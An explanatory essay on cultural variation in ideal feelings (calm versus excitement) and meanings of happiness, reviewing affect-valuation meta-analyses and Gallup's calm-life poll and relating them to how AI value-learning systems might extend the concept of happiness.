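# Cultural differences in ideal feelings and ideas of happiness, and which of them an AI should extend

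## The ideas needed: kinds of good feeling, meanings of happiness, and learned concepts

People in different cultures report wanting somewhat different kinds of good feeling. Some want more excitement, and others want more calm. Speakers of many languages also use their word for happiness to mean good luck as well as a pleasant state of mind. Psychologists have measured these differences since the early 2000s, mostly to understand how culture shapes emotion. The differences also matter for artificial intelligence (AI), because an AI that learns from human data what makes a life go well has to apply what it learned in situations that the people in the data never faced. In those situations, two ideas of happiness that hardly differ in ordinary life can lead to very different results.

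*A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) finds that European Americans still value excitement more than East Asians do. But European Americans have come to value calm more over the past two decades, and East Asian groups differ from one another. These newest data support only part of the best-known version of the cultural finding, that Westerners value excitement while East Asians value calm.

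### Excited and calm feelings

Psychologists often place a feeling on two scales. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is. Arousal is how activated the body is, from drowsy to keyed up. The psychologist James Russell proposed this model in 1980. It is called the circumplex model because emotion words plotted on the two scales fall roughly in a circle.

Stanford psychologist Jeanne Tsai and colleagues divide the circle into eight segments and give a sample word for each. "Excited" is pleasant and high in arousal, "happy" is pleasant and moderate in arousal, and "calm" is pleasant and low in arousal. The remaining segments, continuing around the circle, are "idle" (low arousal, neither pleasant nor unpleasant), "dull", "sad", "fearful" and "aroused" (high arousal, neither pleasant nor unpleasant). The excited and calm segments matter most for what follows. *Ideal affect in daily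 life* (Tsai, 2017) uses "excited states" for feelings such as enthusiasm and elation, and "calm states" for feelings such as peacefulness and serenity. Researchers call these high-arousal positive and low-arousal positive states.

*Studying exercise-induced affect in older adults* gives an example from exercise. Hard interval training might raise both pleasure and arousal, while gentle stretching might raise pleasure but lower arousal. A researcher who asks only whether exercise improved people's mood could get a yes in both cases and miss the difference.

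In much research, "positive affect" leaves out some pleasant feelings, although the term sounds as if it should cover them all. As *There is no happiness in positive affect* explains, a later version of the circumplex turned the axes by 45 degrees, so that "positive affect" runs from excited to sluggish and "negative affect" runs from distressed to relaxed. Relaxation then counts as a lack of distress and adds nothing to the positive score. Oishi (2018), in *Culture and Subjective Well-Being*, points out that the most familiar questionnaire of this type, the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule of 1988, relies on words like excited, enthusiastic and inspired. When Japanese psychologists built their own emotion scale, they included words for relaxed, peaceful and tranquil, and people's answers to those words formed a separate cluster. An AI that learned from a large archive of "positive affect"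 scores could therefore end up with a concept of good feeling that barely includes calm, even though nobody decided that calm was unimportant.

### How people feel and how they would like to feel

Actual affect is how a person feels, on average or at a given moment, and ideal affect is how that person would ideally like to feel. Tsai's questionnaire, the Affect Valuation Index, has people rate the same list of feelings twice on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (all the time), once for how much they actually feel each one in a typical week and once for how much they would like to.

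A nurse on a busy ward finds the job absorbing, and the shifts go by in a rush. The nurse rates excitement 4 and calm 2 for actual affect, but excitement 2 and calm 5 for ideal affect. A colleague on the same ward could have the same actual ratings but the opposite ideals, and might be looking for a transfer to the emergency department. Recording how the two feel at work would not reveal this difference.

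Tsai's affect valuation theory holds that how people actually feel (actual affect) generally differs from how they want to feel (ideal affect), and that culture shapes the ideal more than the actual. If that is right, the choice of data matters a good deal for an AI, because records of actual affect would make two cultures look more alike than records of ideal affect would. But ideal ratings show only what people would like to feel, and a person can be mistaken about whether a life full of that feeling would be a good one.

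### Three things "happiness" can mean

The word "happiness" can refer to a feeling, a favourable judgement of one's life, or good fortune.

The feeling sense is probably the most common in current English. The Happier Lives Institute's *What does happiness mean?* (2025) summarises experiments in which about two thirds of ordinary speakers took happiness to be an emotional state. Within this sense, some philosophers identify happiness with a balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience, and others with a person's whole emotional condition, including moods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Happiness* (2011) separates the two with the case of a deeply distressed woman who keeps so busy that most of her hours are pleasant, apart from occasional tearful breakdowns in quiet moments. Her experience is pleasant on balance, but it would be strange to say that her emotional condition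 is good.

Judging one's life favourably is different from feeling good. An artist may be miserable most days and still wholeheartedly affirm their life. A cancer patient may come to see life differently and feel more satisfied with it than before the diagnosis, while believing that things have got worse. The judgement depends partly on a person's standard for a good enough life, and people can set that standard almost anywhere. Survey researchers usually measure this judgement by asking people to place their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best possible one. The World Happiness Report ranks countries by answers to this question, which is why the Happier Lives Institute suggests that World Life Satisfaction Report would be a more accurate title.

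Good fortune is the oldest of the three meanings. The English word "happiness" comes from "hap", meaning luck, and the ancient Greek *eudaimon* described someone with a good guiding spirit. Dictionaries in many countries still list this sense. Unlike a feeling or a judgement, which are in the mind, good fortune lies in a person's circumstances, such as a good harvest, healthy children or a war that passed them by. Someone can therefore be fortunate without noticing it.

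Philosophers also use "happiness" for well-being, meaning whatever is ultimately good for a person. Using the word this way makes a value judgement, so it is best to keep this sense apart from the three descriptive ones. Hedonists say well-being consists of pleasant experience, desire theorists say it consists of getting what one wants, and objective-list theorists say things like friendship and knowledge are good for people whatever they feel or want. A feeling, a judgement or a piece of good luck may each be part of well-being, or evidence of it, and people rarely say which they mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows the phrase "mongrel concept" for happiness, which seems fair.

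### What happens when an AI learns a mongrel concept

A welfare-learning system is an AI that infers from human data what makes lives go well and then acts to promote it. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong describes a miniature one in *Reward splintering for AI design*. The AI deals with people one at a time, and after each exchange the person clicks a button to report being happy or disappointed with it. The AI gets a reward for each happy click. Later it starts tracking whether people smile, and it finds that smiles and happy clicks coincide almost perfectly. Based on these records, its reward could depend on the click, the smile, or some mixture. This ambiguity does no harm as long as whatever produces more smiles also produces more clicks. But then the AI meets people who smile and leave without clicking, and bored people who click at random. Pursuing clicks now requires different behavior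 from pursuing smiles, and the old records are consistent with either goal.

Armstrong calls it model splintering when features that occurred together as a system learned a concept no longer do so in new situations. Happiness is an obvious candidate. The essay's trial definition mentions joy, contentment and luck within two sentences, and adds brain chemicals, smiles and survey answers as further signs. These usually occur together, which is why one word can cover them all. Scott Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) likewise treats happiness as a mix of correlated properties that diverge at the extremes.

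The same thing has happened to concepts people care about just as much. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of death. People once defined death as the heart stopping, which worked well because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain all occurred together. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and have the patient up and about the next day. A police AI that still used the old definition would arrest heart-transplant surgeons. People instead redefined death as the death of the brain. Concept extrapolation means carrying a concept into a setting where its usual features no longer occur together, while trying to keep as much of the old meaning as possible.

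An extension of a learned concept is a particular way of applying it to new situations. Sometimes only one extension is sensible. For example, a car in a new colour is still a car. But an old concept can also have several legitimate extensions, as Armstrong said in episode 18 of AXRP (2022), a podcast on AI safety research. His example is temperature, which began as the everyday idea that it feels hot or cold today. Physicists extended that idea to a quantity that relates energy to entropy, and neuroscientists extended it to the sensation they study. Nobody has to choose between the two. Happiness seems more like temperature than like the car. One extension of it might follow calm, another excitement, and a third good fortune.

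An AI that acts on the concept of happiness does have to choose whom it covers, and that choice may harm people. Armstrong considers people with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories. If a psychologist decides that "happy" does not quite describe them, only the vocabulary changes slightly. If an AI that promotes happiness decides the same, it stops aiming at their happiness and can freely sacrifice it to something else. Armstrong's instinct is to include these people in the concept and exclude a simple program that prints "I am happy" forever, though he treats both as judgement calls.

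### Two systems that agree until they act

In an imaginary small harbour town, households with pleasant lives also have quiet evenings, lively festivals and money in the bank, while struggling households have less of everything. Nobody is calm and excited at the same moment, but a household can have plenty of both over a year. Each household has a score from 0 to 10 on each of four features: pleasant, calm, lively and fortunate. One household scores 2 on all four, another scores 5 and a third scores 8.

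Two welfare-learning systems are trained on these households. The first learns to measure welfare as pleasant plus calm, the second as pleasant plus lively. Both rate the three households at 4, 10 and 16. They agree on every case in the training data, and no test limited to households of this type could tell them apart.

Now the town lets the systems plan its public spending and free time, so for the first time they can raise one feature in a way that lowers another. There are three plans to choose from.

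| Plan | Pleasant | Calm | Lively | Fortunate | First system | Second system | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 8 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 17 | 9 | 13 |
| Festival | 8 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 17 | 13 |
| Mixed | 8 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 13 | 13 | 13 |

The first system picks the quiet plan and the second picks the festival plan, and both choices are consistent with the training data. As the "fortunate" column shows, both plans also spend the town's savings. Neither system counts this as a loss, because in the training data fortune never varied separately from the features they were already using. A resident for whom happiness means good fortune would object to both plans, but nothing in the training data required either system to learn that objection.

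*Reward splintering for AI design* proposes a way to measure how far such candidates have diverged. It first averages the scores that the two systems give their own favourite plans. Both scores are 17 here, so the average is 17. It then finds the single plan with the highest average score across both systems, which is only 13. The difference of 4 is the degree of splintering. Among the original households the difference is zero, because both systems rank the same household highest, with a score of 16. A system that tracked this difference would at least detect that it had moved beyond familiar cases.

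It would have no basis for choosing what to do next. Armstrong suggests that where several extrapolations remain possible, a system might settle for a conservative mix of them. The simplest mix is an average, but in the harbour town an average can't decide between the three plans, since each scores 13. If the weights shift slightly, to 51 per cent for the first system and 49 per cent for the second, the quiet plan wins outright and the festivals and savings are dropped. Real differences between cultures are less neat, and we need evidence to tell how large they are. But better data alone may not settle which version of happiness a system should extend when people's ideas of it differ, or whether an average of the versions is a coherent goal.

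## Rating-scale surveys of how people want to feel

Most of the evidence on how much ideal feelings differ between cultures comes from one questionnaire, the Affect Valuation Index. Since the early 2000s, researchers have given it to thousands of people, mostly European Americans, East Asian Americans and East Asians. Their answers differ by culture, but most of the differences are modest. The best-known finding about calm has reversed, and the largest gap between European Americans and East Asians concerns feelings that hardly anyone wants.

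### Affect valuation theory and its questionnaire

Affect valuation theory has three premises:

1. How people actually feel differs from how they would ideally like to feel.
2. Culture shapes ideal affect more than actual affect, while temperament shapes actual affect more than ideal affect.
3. People act, knowingly or not, in ways that bring them closer to their ideal affect.

The third premise has become broader. In 2007 Tsai predicted that a gap between actual and ideal affect would lead people to do things that change their mood. Tsai and colleagues now say that ideal affect matters for behaviour in general, including whom people befriend, hire and share money with. A premise this broad is hard to refute, and testing it takes experiments, whereas surveys provide evidence mainly about the first two premises.

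The Affect Valuation Index uses the same five-point scale for actual and ideal ratings: 1 means never, 2 a small amount of the time, 3 half the time, 4 most of the time and 5 all the time. Researchers average the ratings for "excited", "enthusiastic" and "elated" into a score for excited states, and the ratings for "calm", "peaceful" and "relaxed" into a score for calm states. Other sets of words cover feelings that are simply pleasant ("happy", "content", "satisfied") and several kinds of unpleasant feeling.

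The questions concern a typical week, so they don't show what someone wants to feel at a funeral or before an exam. They are also about what people would like to feel, whereas Eid and Diener (2001) had earlier asked how appropriate or desirable each emotion was. A mourner can think grief is appropriate without wanting more of it. The emotion words have to keep their meaning when translated into at least a dozen languages, and some are unclear even in the original. Researchers have sometimes dropped "euphoria" because too many participants didn't know what it meant.

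### The 2006 studies

Tsai, Knutson and Fung published the first tests of the theory in 2006, in *Cultural variation in affect valuation*. They argued that American culture encourages people to influence others and to change their circumstances to suit themselves. Doing so takes action, and excitement helps people act. East Asian cultures, they argued, encourage people to adjust to others and to circumstances. People then have to hold back and pay attention to what is going on, which is easier when they are calm. The researchers therefore predicted that European Americans would want to feel excitement more than East Asians do, and that East Asians would place more value on calm.

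The results mostly matched the predictions. European Americans wanted excited states more and calm states less than East Asian Americans did in one study, and than Hong Kong Chinese did in another. The groups did not differ significantly in how excited or calm they actually felt.

Chinese Americans wanted excitement as much as European Americans did, but they wanted calm more than both European Americans and Hong Kong Chinese did. Tsai and colleagues suggest that their immigrant parents may have passed on more traditional ideas than people in Hong Kong now held. That may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

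In the 2006 work, people whose actual feelings fell further short of their ideals also reported more symptoms of depression. The shortfall that mattered most was in excitement for European Americans and in calm for Hong Kong Chinese, while both mattered for Chinese Americans. If that pattern holds up, a welfare-learning system that used the same warning sign for everyone would miss some people who were doing badly.

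### Pooling two decades of answers

By the 2020s many teams had used the index, often for purposes unrelated to culture. Tsai and colleagues gathered this work into a meta-analysis for the journal *Psychological Bulletin*. They asked for each participant's original answers and recalculated everyone's scores from the same words. They could not combine the published averages, as an ordinary meta-analysis does, because many papers reported only some of the ratings and different teams had used different words.

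The final sample included 31,034 participants in 124 datasets, from 70 published and 18 unpublished reports. The cultural comparisons included 10,538 European Americans, 1,939 East Asian Americans and 8,321 East Asians.

People in some cultures choose the ends of a rating scale more often than people in others. To correct for this, the researchers used ipsatized scores. They subtracted each person's average rating across all the words from each of that person's ratings, then divided the result by how widely that person's ratings varied.

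Suppose one person rates "excited" and "calm" 5 and rates "dull" and "nervous" 1. Another gives the same four words 4, 4, 2 and 2. Both average 3, but the first person's ratings lie twice as far from that average. After ipsatizing, both people score +1, +1, −1 and −1, so their ideals look identical. This is the right result if the second person simply avoids extreme answers, but it erases a real difference if that person wants a milder emotional life. Ipsatized scores also can't show that one culture wants more of every feeling than another, because each person's scores average zero.

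People who often feel excited tend to want more excitement, so the main comparisons of ideal affect also hold actual affect constant. In effect, they test whether European Americans or East Asians want more excitement when both report feeling equally excited.

### How large the differences are

European Americans score 0.68 for wanting excited states, East Asian Americans 0.63 and East Asians 0.53. All three differences are statistically significant, so this half of the 2006 result holds in a much larger body of data.

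The 2006 finding about calm does not replicate. European Americans score 0.98 for wanting calm states and East Asians 0.92, the reverse of the earlier order. East Asian Americans score highest at 1.01, though not significantly above European Americans. All three groups also want calm more than excitement, which fits poorly with the idea that Westerners prefer excitement.

Researchers compare gaps like these using the effect size d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. The gap of 0.15 in wanting excitement, divided by a spread of about 0.47, gives d = 0.32. The gap in wanting calm gives d = 0.15.

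If scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, a d of 0.32 means that the two distributions overlap by about 87 per cent. A randomly chosen European American would then have about a 59 per cent chance of outscoring a randomly chosen East Asian, compared with 50 per cent if the groups did not differ. These figures come from the formulas 2Φ(−d/2) and Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

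| Gap in ideal affect | d | Overlap | Chance that a random member of the higher group scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm states: European Americans over East Asians | 0.15 | 94% | 54% |
| Excited states: European Americans over East Asians | 0.32 | 87% | 59% |
| Pleasant minus unpleasant: European Americans over East Asians | 0.48 | 81% | 63% |
| Dull feelings: East Asians over European Americans | 0.51 | 80% | 64% |
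| Excited states: South Koreans over Japanese | 0.85 | 67% | 73% |

An AI that knew only where someone's family came from would therefore know very little about whether that person wanted excitement, and would do much better to ask. Small differences in averages could still matter to a system that sets one policy for a whole population, since a slight difference was enough to decide the harbour town's plans.

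### European Americans have come to want more calm

Tsai and colleagues had predicted that European Americans would come to want calm more, but still expected East Asians to want it most. Even in the 2006 paper, the European Americans in the first study, conducted before the attacks of September 11, 2001, wanted excitement more than calm, while those in the second wanted the two about equally. Later studies had conflicting results about which group wanted calm more.

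In the pooled data, European Americans' ideal ratings of calm rose by about 0.009 points a year on the five-point scale. Over twenty years that comes to 0.18 points, or roughly a quarter of the typical spread among European Americans. The other two groups show no significant trend in ideal calm, and ideal ratings of excitement have not changed in any of the three groups.

The evidence for this rise is fairly weak. The yearly increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.017 points, so the change over two decades could be anywhere from trivial to substantial. The difference in trend between the cultural groups narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053). Each year's answers also come from different people, and those recruited in 2020 may have differed from those recruited in 2005 in other ways.

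Over the same period, European Americans reported feeling less excited, less calm and more nervous or hostile. Tsai and colleagues suspect that European Americans want calm more because they feel it less, and point to terrorism, financial crises, gun violence, political polarization and social media. They also mention the spread of meditation. Someone who has learned to appreciate calm through meditation may go on wanting it, but someone who wants calm because life is stressful may want something else once the stress is gone. An AI system that had recorded this wish as a permanent preference would keep promoting calm even after the person wanted something else.

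### Feelings people would rather not have

East Asians give higher ideal ratings to feeling dull, sleepy or sluggish than European Americans do (d = 0.51). This is the widest gap between the two groups, larger than the gaps for excitement and calm. East Asians also give higher ideal ratings to feeling hostile, nervous or fearful (d = 0.22).

Psychologists describe this as East Asians "valuing" negative states more, which can be misleading. On the original scale, where 2 means "a small amount of the time", the average ideal rating for dull feelings is 1.77 among East Asians and 1.39 among European Americans. Both groups want to feel dull very little, and European Americans come closer to not wanting it at all.

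Sims and colleagues (2015) had already found a broader version of this difference. To measure how far people want to maximize the positive and minimize the negative, they subtracted how much people wanted unpleasant feelings from how much they wanted pleasant ones. European Americans scored highest, followed by Chinese Americans, then Chinese people in Beijing and Hong Kong. In the meta-analysis, European Americans and East Asian Americans score about the same, and both score well above East Asians (d = 0.48 for European Americans versus East Asians). This result is not independent of the one for dull feelings, because the calculation includes those ratings.

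People in these groups differ less over which pleasant feelings they want than over how free of unpleasant feelings a good life should be. For a welfare-learning system, this difference may matter more than the contrast between excitement and calm. A system that learned to count every sluggish or anxious hour as a loss would fit the average European American's answers better than the average East Asian's, even if it didn't favour excitement over calm.

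The *Supplemental Materials for A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* show that European Americans want to feel astonished or surprised more than East Asians do (d = 0.39). This difference gets little attention, although it is larger than the one for excited states. The index treats these feelings as high in arousal but neither pleasant nor unpleasant, so part of the cultural difference may be that European Americans want more stimulation for its own sake.

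### Differences inside the groups

East Asian groups can differ more from one another in how much they want to feel excited than East Asians as a whole differ from European Americans. Japanese participants score 0.28 for wanting excited states, Chinese 0.53, Taiwanese 0.59 and South Koreans 0.64. The difference between Japan and South Korea (d = 0.85) is more than two and a half times the gap between European Americans and East Asians as a whole. A random South Korean would outscore a random Japanese person about 73 per cent of the time, and the two distributions overlap by about 67 per cent. The South Korean average is also close to the European American average of 0.68, but the two figures come from separate statistical models, so the comparison is rough.

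Tsai and colleagues had predicted that South Koreans would want more excitement, because the country has many Christians and a large American military presence. Earlier work had linked Christianity to wanting excited states. The data show the predicted difference but don't test the explanation. The sample included only about 600 South Koreans, and the estimate of how much they want calm is so imprecise that the true value could be higher or lower than any other group's.

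Because of this variation, the East Asian average depends partly on how many participants were recruited from each group. Slightly more than half of the East Asians in the comparison are Chinese (about two thirds of those are Hong Kong Chinese), and roughly a quarter are Japanese. More Japanese participants would have widened the gap between European Americans and East Asians in wanting excitement, and more South Koreans would have narrowed it.

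Across the three cultural groups, the wish for excitement falls by about 0.006 points with each year of age. Over fifty years that is 0.3 points, about the same as the difference between European Americans and East Asians on the original scale. Older East Asians and East Asian Americans also want calm slightly less than younger ones do, while age makes no difference to European Americans' wish for calm. So the data don't support the idea that everyone comes to prefer calm as they age. They also can't separate the effects of growing older from those of having grown up in a different era.

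Women want calm more than men do in all three groups. The difference, 0.063 on the ipsatized scale, is about as large as the one between European Americans and East Asians. East Asian women also want excitement more than East Asian men do, but East Asian American women want it less than East Asian American men do, and European American men and women don't differ.

The lower people place themselves on a five-step scale of income or social status, the more they want calm, with a difference of about 0.15 points between the top and bottom steps. Tsai and colleagues had expected this because people with less money tend to depend more on others and adjust to them, but they accept that fatigue and stress could explain it just as well. Contrary to their prediction, status made no difference to how much people wanted excitement. Only about a quarter of the participants answered a question about status,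 so these results rest on much less data than the others.

### Whether culture shapes ideals more than feelings

The theory's first premise, that actual and ideal affect differ, holds up well. On average, people rate their actual excitement 2.76 and their ideal excitement 3.54, and their actual calm 3.06 and their ideal calm 3.95. How people feel also predicts how they would like to feel only to a limited extent. The correlation between actual and ideal ratings is 0.44 for excited states and 0.28 for calm ones, where 1 would mean perfect prediction.

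Support for the second premise is more mixed. In the main analysis, the gap between European Americans and East Asians is d = 0.32 for ideal excitement and only 0.08 for actual excitement. But each figure is calculated with the other kind of rating held constant. Without that adjustment, the gap is 0.39 for ideal excitement and 0.24 for actual excitement. The gap in ideal excitement is still larger, but less than twice as large instead of four times.

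The order reverses for "happy", "content" and "satisfied", the words closest to everyday happiness. In the *Supplemental Materials*, European Americans and East Asians differ less in how much they want these feelings (d = 0.20) than in how much they report having them (d = 0.37). A similar exception appears within East Asia. Japanese participants report feeling much duller than Chinese participants do (d = 0.81), but the two groups differ far less in how dull they want to feel (d = 0.25).

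Data on how people actually feel would therefore understate how much these cultures differ in their wish for excitement, as the theory implies. But data on how happy people say they feel would overstate how much the cultures differ in how happy they want to feel. Designers choosing between data on actual and ideal feelings can't rely on one rule for every feeling.

### Whether the questionnaire works the same way everywhere

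All these comparisons assume measurement invariance, the condition that a questionnaire works the same way in each group. Tsai and colleagues tested two levels. The weaker level requires each word to track the underlying feeling equally closely in every group. The stronger level also requires that people from different groups who want a feeling equally give each word the same rating on average. Group averages can be safely compared only if the stronger level holds.

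The index has 16 scales, eight for actual affect and eight for ideal affect. On the original ratings, nearly all of the scales met the weaker standard, but only five met the stronger one. Tsai and colleagues attributed this to people's response habits and used ipsatized scores to correct for them. But when they tested the ipsatized scores against the weaker standard, the scale for ideal excited states failed (*Supplemental Materials*).

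Averages for single words show why this is a problem. European Americans' ideal score is 0.33 higher than East Asians' on "excited", but only 0.10 higher on "enthusiastic" and "elated", which are supposed to measure the same thing. Among the calm words, European Americans are 0.13 higher on "calm", almost level on "relaxed" and very slightly lower on "peaceful". The reversal of the 2006 finding therefore depends heavily on the word "calm". A habit of avoiding extreme answers should affect the words in a set roughly equally. Uneven gaps look more like differences in what the words mean once translated, which ipsatizing can't fix.

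Answering habits may still distort the original ratings. East Asians' ideal ratings are closer to the middle of the scale than European Americans' for excited, calm, dull and fearful feelings alike, which is what a preference for moderate answers would produce. Such a preference would also shift ideal ratings more than actual ones, because ideals tend to lie towards the ends of the scale while actual feelings are mostly nearer the middle. It could therefore make culture seem to shape ideals more than actual feelings. The gaps between the groups shrink after ipsatizing but don't disappear, so answering habits are probably not the whole explanation.

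The samples are also narrow. About 61 per cent of participants came from university samples, and the average age was 26. Around 81 per cent of the data came from the United States, Canada and East Asia, and all the African data came from 208 people in Ghana. The results provide little evidence about how most of the world wants to feel, and none about India, which had no sample of its own.

Half of the data used in the cultural comparisons came from projects with Tsai as a co-author. A team that expects a difference may recruit people or design studies in ways that make it easier to find. The researchers therefore analysed data from Tsai's projects and other teams' data separately, and ran several other checks. The table shows the size of the gap (d) between European Americans and East Asians in each analysis. East Asians score higher on the two sets of unpleasant feelings, and European Americans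 score higher on the rest.

| Ideal affect | Main analysis | Original ratings | Actual affect not held constant | Tsai's team | Other teams | University samples | Community samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excited | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Calm | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.11 (n.s.) | 0.11 (n.s.) | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Hostile, nervous, fearful | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.17 (n.s.) | 0.18 | 0.36 |
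| Dull, sleepy, sluggish | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Pleasant minus unpleasant | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

(n.s. = not statistically significant)

European Americans' stronger wish for excitement holds up in every check, as do the gaps for dull feelings and for wanting pleasant over unpleasant feelings. All three differences appear in both published and unpublished studies and remain after adjusting for age, gender and year. The excitement gap is slightly larger in other teams' data than in Tsai's.

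The result for calm is less secure. It is not significant in the data from Tsai's team, or when the analysis doesn't hold actual affect constant. This is too weak a basis to conclude that European Americans now want calm more than East Asians do, but none of these analyses reproduces the 2006 pattern, in which East Asians wanted it more.

The gap for hostile, nervous and fearful feelings is not statistically significant in data from teams other than Tsai's, although Tsai and colleagues write that it holds across research teams. The other teams' estimate is only a little smaller than the one from Tsai's data and much less precise, so the gap may well be real, but those data don't establish it.

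East Asian Americans are the least consistent group. Depending on the feeling and the sample, they resemble European Americans, resemble East Asians or fall in between. This variation is to be expected, because the category includes both the children of immigrants and people whose families have lived in the United States for five generations.

None of these checks can rule out a problem with the translated words, because every column of the table relies on the same translations. Ruling that out requires a different kind of question, such as Gallup's, which asks people directly whether they would prefer a calm life or an exciting one.

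## International polls: a calm or an exciting life, and how much happiness is enough

In 2020 the polling company Gallup asked people in 116 countries and territories, "Would you rather live an exciting life or a calm life?" Crabtree and Lai report in *The World Prefers a Calm Life to an Exciting Life* that 72 per cent chose the calm life and 16 per cent the exciting one. Nobody had to rate a feeling on a scale, so a habit of avoiding extreme ratings can't explain the result. The samples also represented whole adult populations, whereas most of the rating surveys relied on university students.

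### The 2020 Gallup question

The question came out of a complaint that research on well-being had a Western slant. In its World Poll, Gallup had asked people about enjoyment for years but had asked little about calm. In August 2019 Gallup and a Japanese foundation, Wellbeing for Planet Earth, brought 12 researchers to Kyoto to propose and vote on topics that the poll had missed. Gallup added nine new questions to the poll in 2020 (Lomas, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2022, *Balance and harmony in the Gallup World Poll*).

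Interviewers asked 121,207 people these questions by telephone or face to face, typically about 1,000 per country. Respondents could also answer "both" or "neither". The last column below gives the share who chose the calm life among those who picked one of the two.

| Region | Calm life | Exciting life | Both | Calm, among those who picked one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia | 85% | 10% | 3% | 89% |
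| Latin America | 82% | 15% | 3% | 85% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 77% | 15% | 7% | 84% |
| United States and Canada | 75% | 22% | 3% | 77% |
| Australia and New Zealand | 73% | 22% | 5% | 77% |
| Russia, Caucasus and Central Asia | 73% | 23% | 4% | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 71% | 21% | 8% | 77% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 70% | 18% | 12% | 80% |
| Western Europe | 68% | 24% | 7% | 74% |
| Southeast Asia | 68% | 21% | 9% | 76% |
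| South Asia | 56% | 16% | 24% | 78% |

East Asians choose a calm life most often, ten points more than people in the United States and Canada, as the familiar contrast between East and West would predict. The other regions fit that contrast poorly. Latin Americans choose calm almost as often as East Asians do, and Western Europeans choose it as often as Southeast Asians. Even Western Europeans prefer a calm life to an exciting life by nearly three to one.

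South Asia has the lowest figure for calm, but South Asians are less likely than North Americans to choose excitement, and nearly a quarter of them said "both". Among those who picked one life, South Asians chose calm about as often as Americans and Canadians did. Some of the variation in "both" answers may come from the interviewers, since the question offers only two lives. But if the answers are sincere, a welfare-learning system trained only on choices between two options would have no record of the South Asians who wanted both.

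Crabtree and Lai name two exceptions to the general preference for calm: Georgia, where more people wanted an exciting life, and Vietnam, where neither life was clearly ahead. Calm led by at least 15 points everywhere else. The country figures in the 2022 World Happiness Report's *Insights from the First Global Survey of Balance and Harmony* vary far more than the regional averages. About 94 per cent of people in Cameroon and Congo Brazzaville chose calm, compared with 91 per cent in Hong Kong, 53 per cent in Iceland and 38 per cent in Vietnam. In the chapter's figures, calm also fell short of half in Kyrgyzstan, Israel and Cambodia, although its text describes calm as the majority choice in every country except Georgia and Vietnam.

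### Which countries and people prefer calm

Vietnam also had the world's highest share of people who said they had felt calm for much of the previous day, at 95 per cent. People there may seem to want what they lack, but this pattern does not hold across all 116 countries. Joshanloo (2022), in *Mental Balance in 116 Nations*, combined three of the new questions into an index of how calm, at peace and balanced people felt. The index's correlation with the share preferring a calm life was −0.05, which is practically zero.

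Individualism, researchers' most common explanation for why Westerners like excitement, does little better. Its correlation with preferring calm is −0.24. That is in the expected direction, but individualism would account for only about 6 per cent of the variation between countries, and with data for just 63 countries the result is not statistically significant. National income has a correlation of −0.15. The strongest correlation among the 21 measures, 0.25, was with how much worry, sadness, stress and anger people had felt the day before. Joshanloo reasonably concludes that researchers don't yet know much about why some countries prefer calm more than others.

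The World Happiness Report chapter gives wealth a slightly larger role. Income per person correlates at −0.21 with choosing a calm life and at 0.37 with choosing an exciting one. One explanation it offers is that people in rich countries feel secure enough to seek excitement, while people in poor ones would welcome some peace.

Age matters more than most of these national differences. In the same poll, 64 per cent of adults under 35 preferred a calm life, compared with 86 per cent of those aged 50 and over. This 22-point gap is more than twice the gap between East Asia and North America. Women chose calm somewhat more often than men (75 to 70 per cent). But calm is no more popular in countries with many people over 65 than in younger countries (the correlation is −0.12), so a pattern among individuals does not always hold between countries.

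### The pandemic year

Gallup did most of the interviews in 2020 and the rest in early 2021, when many people had good reason to be tired of upheaval. Joshanloo had no earlier answers to compare them with, so it's impossible to tell how much the pandemic raised the preference for calm. Gallup changed its questions over the next two years and in 2022 settled on 12 about balance and harmony, which Lomas and colleagues intended to keep the same from then on.

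The pandemic probably doesn't explain the whole result, because 28 per cent of the world's adults would have to switch from preferring a calm life to preferring an exciting one for the two to be equally popular. Joshanloo also points to research finding that average life satisfaction changed little in 2020, though people's wishes could have changed even if their satisfaction didn't. The ranking of countries is less reliable than the overall preference, because the pandemic hit them at different times and with different severity.

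### Why a choice and a rating can disagree

The poll seems to contradict the 2025 meta-analysis of rating surveys. In the poll, East Asians chose a calm life more often than Americans and Canadians did, but in the meta-analysis, they rated calm slightly lower as an ideal than European Americans did.

Both results can be true, because a choice between two things depends on how much more a person wants one than the other. Suppose one person rates ideal calm 5 and ideal excitement 4, while another rates them 4 and 2. The second person would choose calm over excitement more readily, despite wanting calm less than the first does. The group averages follow this pattern. Ideal calm exceeds ideal excitement by 0.30 among European Americans and by 0.39 among East Asians. East Asians want slightly less calm but a good deal less excitement, so they would choose calm more readily.

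The effect sizes are similar too. Shares of 85 and 75 per cent correspond to a d of about 0.36, close to the d of 0.32 for wanting excited states. This assumes that the preference for calm over excitement is normally distributed in each region, and that everyone above the same cut-off picks the calm life.

The same reasoning applies to age. In the rating surveys, older people wanted less excitement than younger people but did not want more calm. They would still choose a calm life over an exciting one more often, because excitement appealed to them less.

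Another source of disagreement is that the poll asked about a calm life, not calm feelings. A calm life can mean steady work, a safe street and no emergencies, and someone who wants all that may still love the excitement of a wedding or a football match. The World Happiness Report chapter acknowledges that words like "calm" and "peace" can describe either a state of mind or a person's circumstances, and that the poll can't show which one respondents meant. The weak links with poverty, distress and a sense of injustice suggest that at least some meant circumstances.

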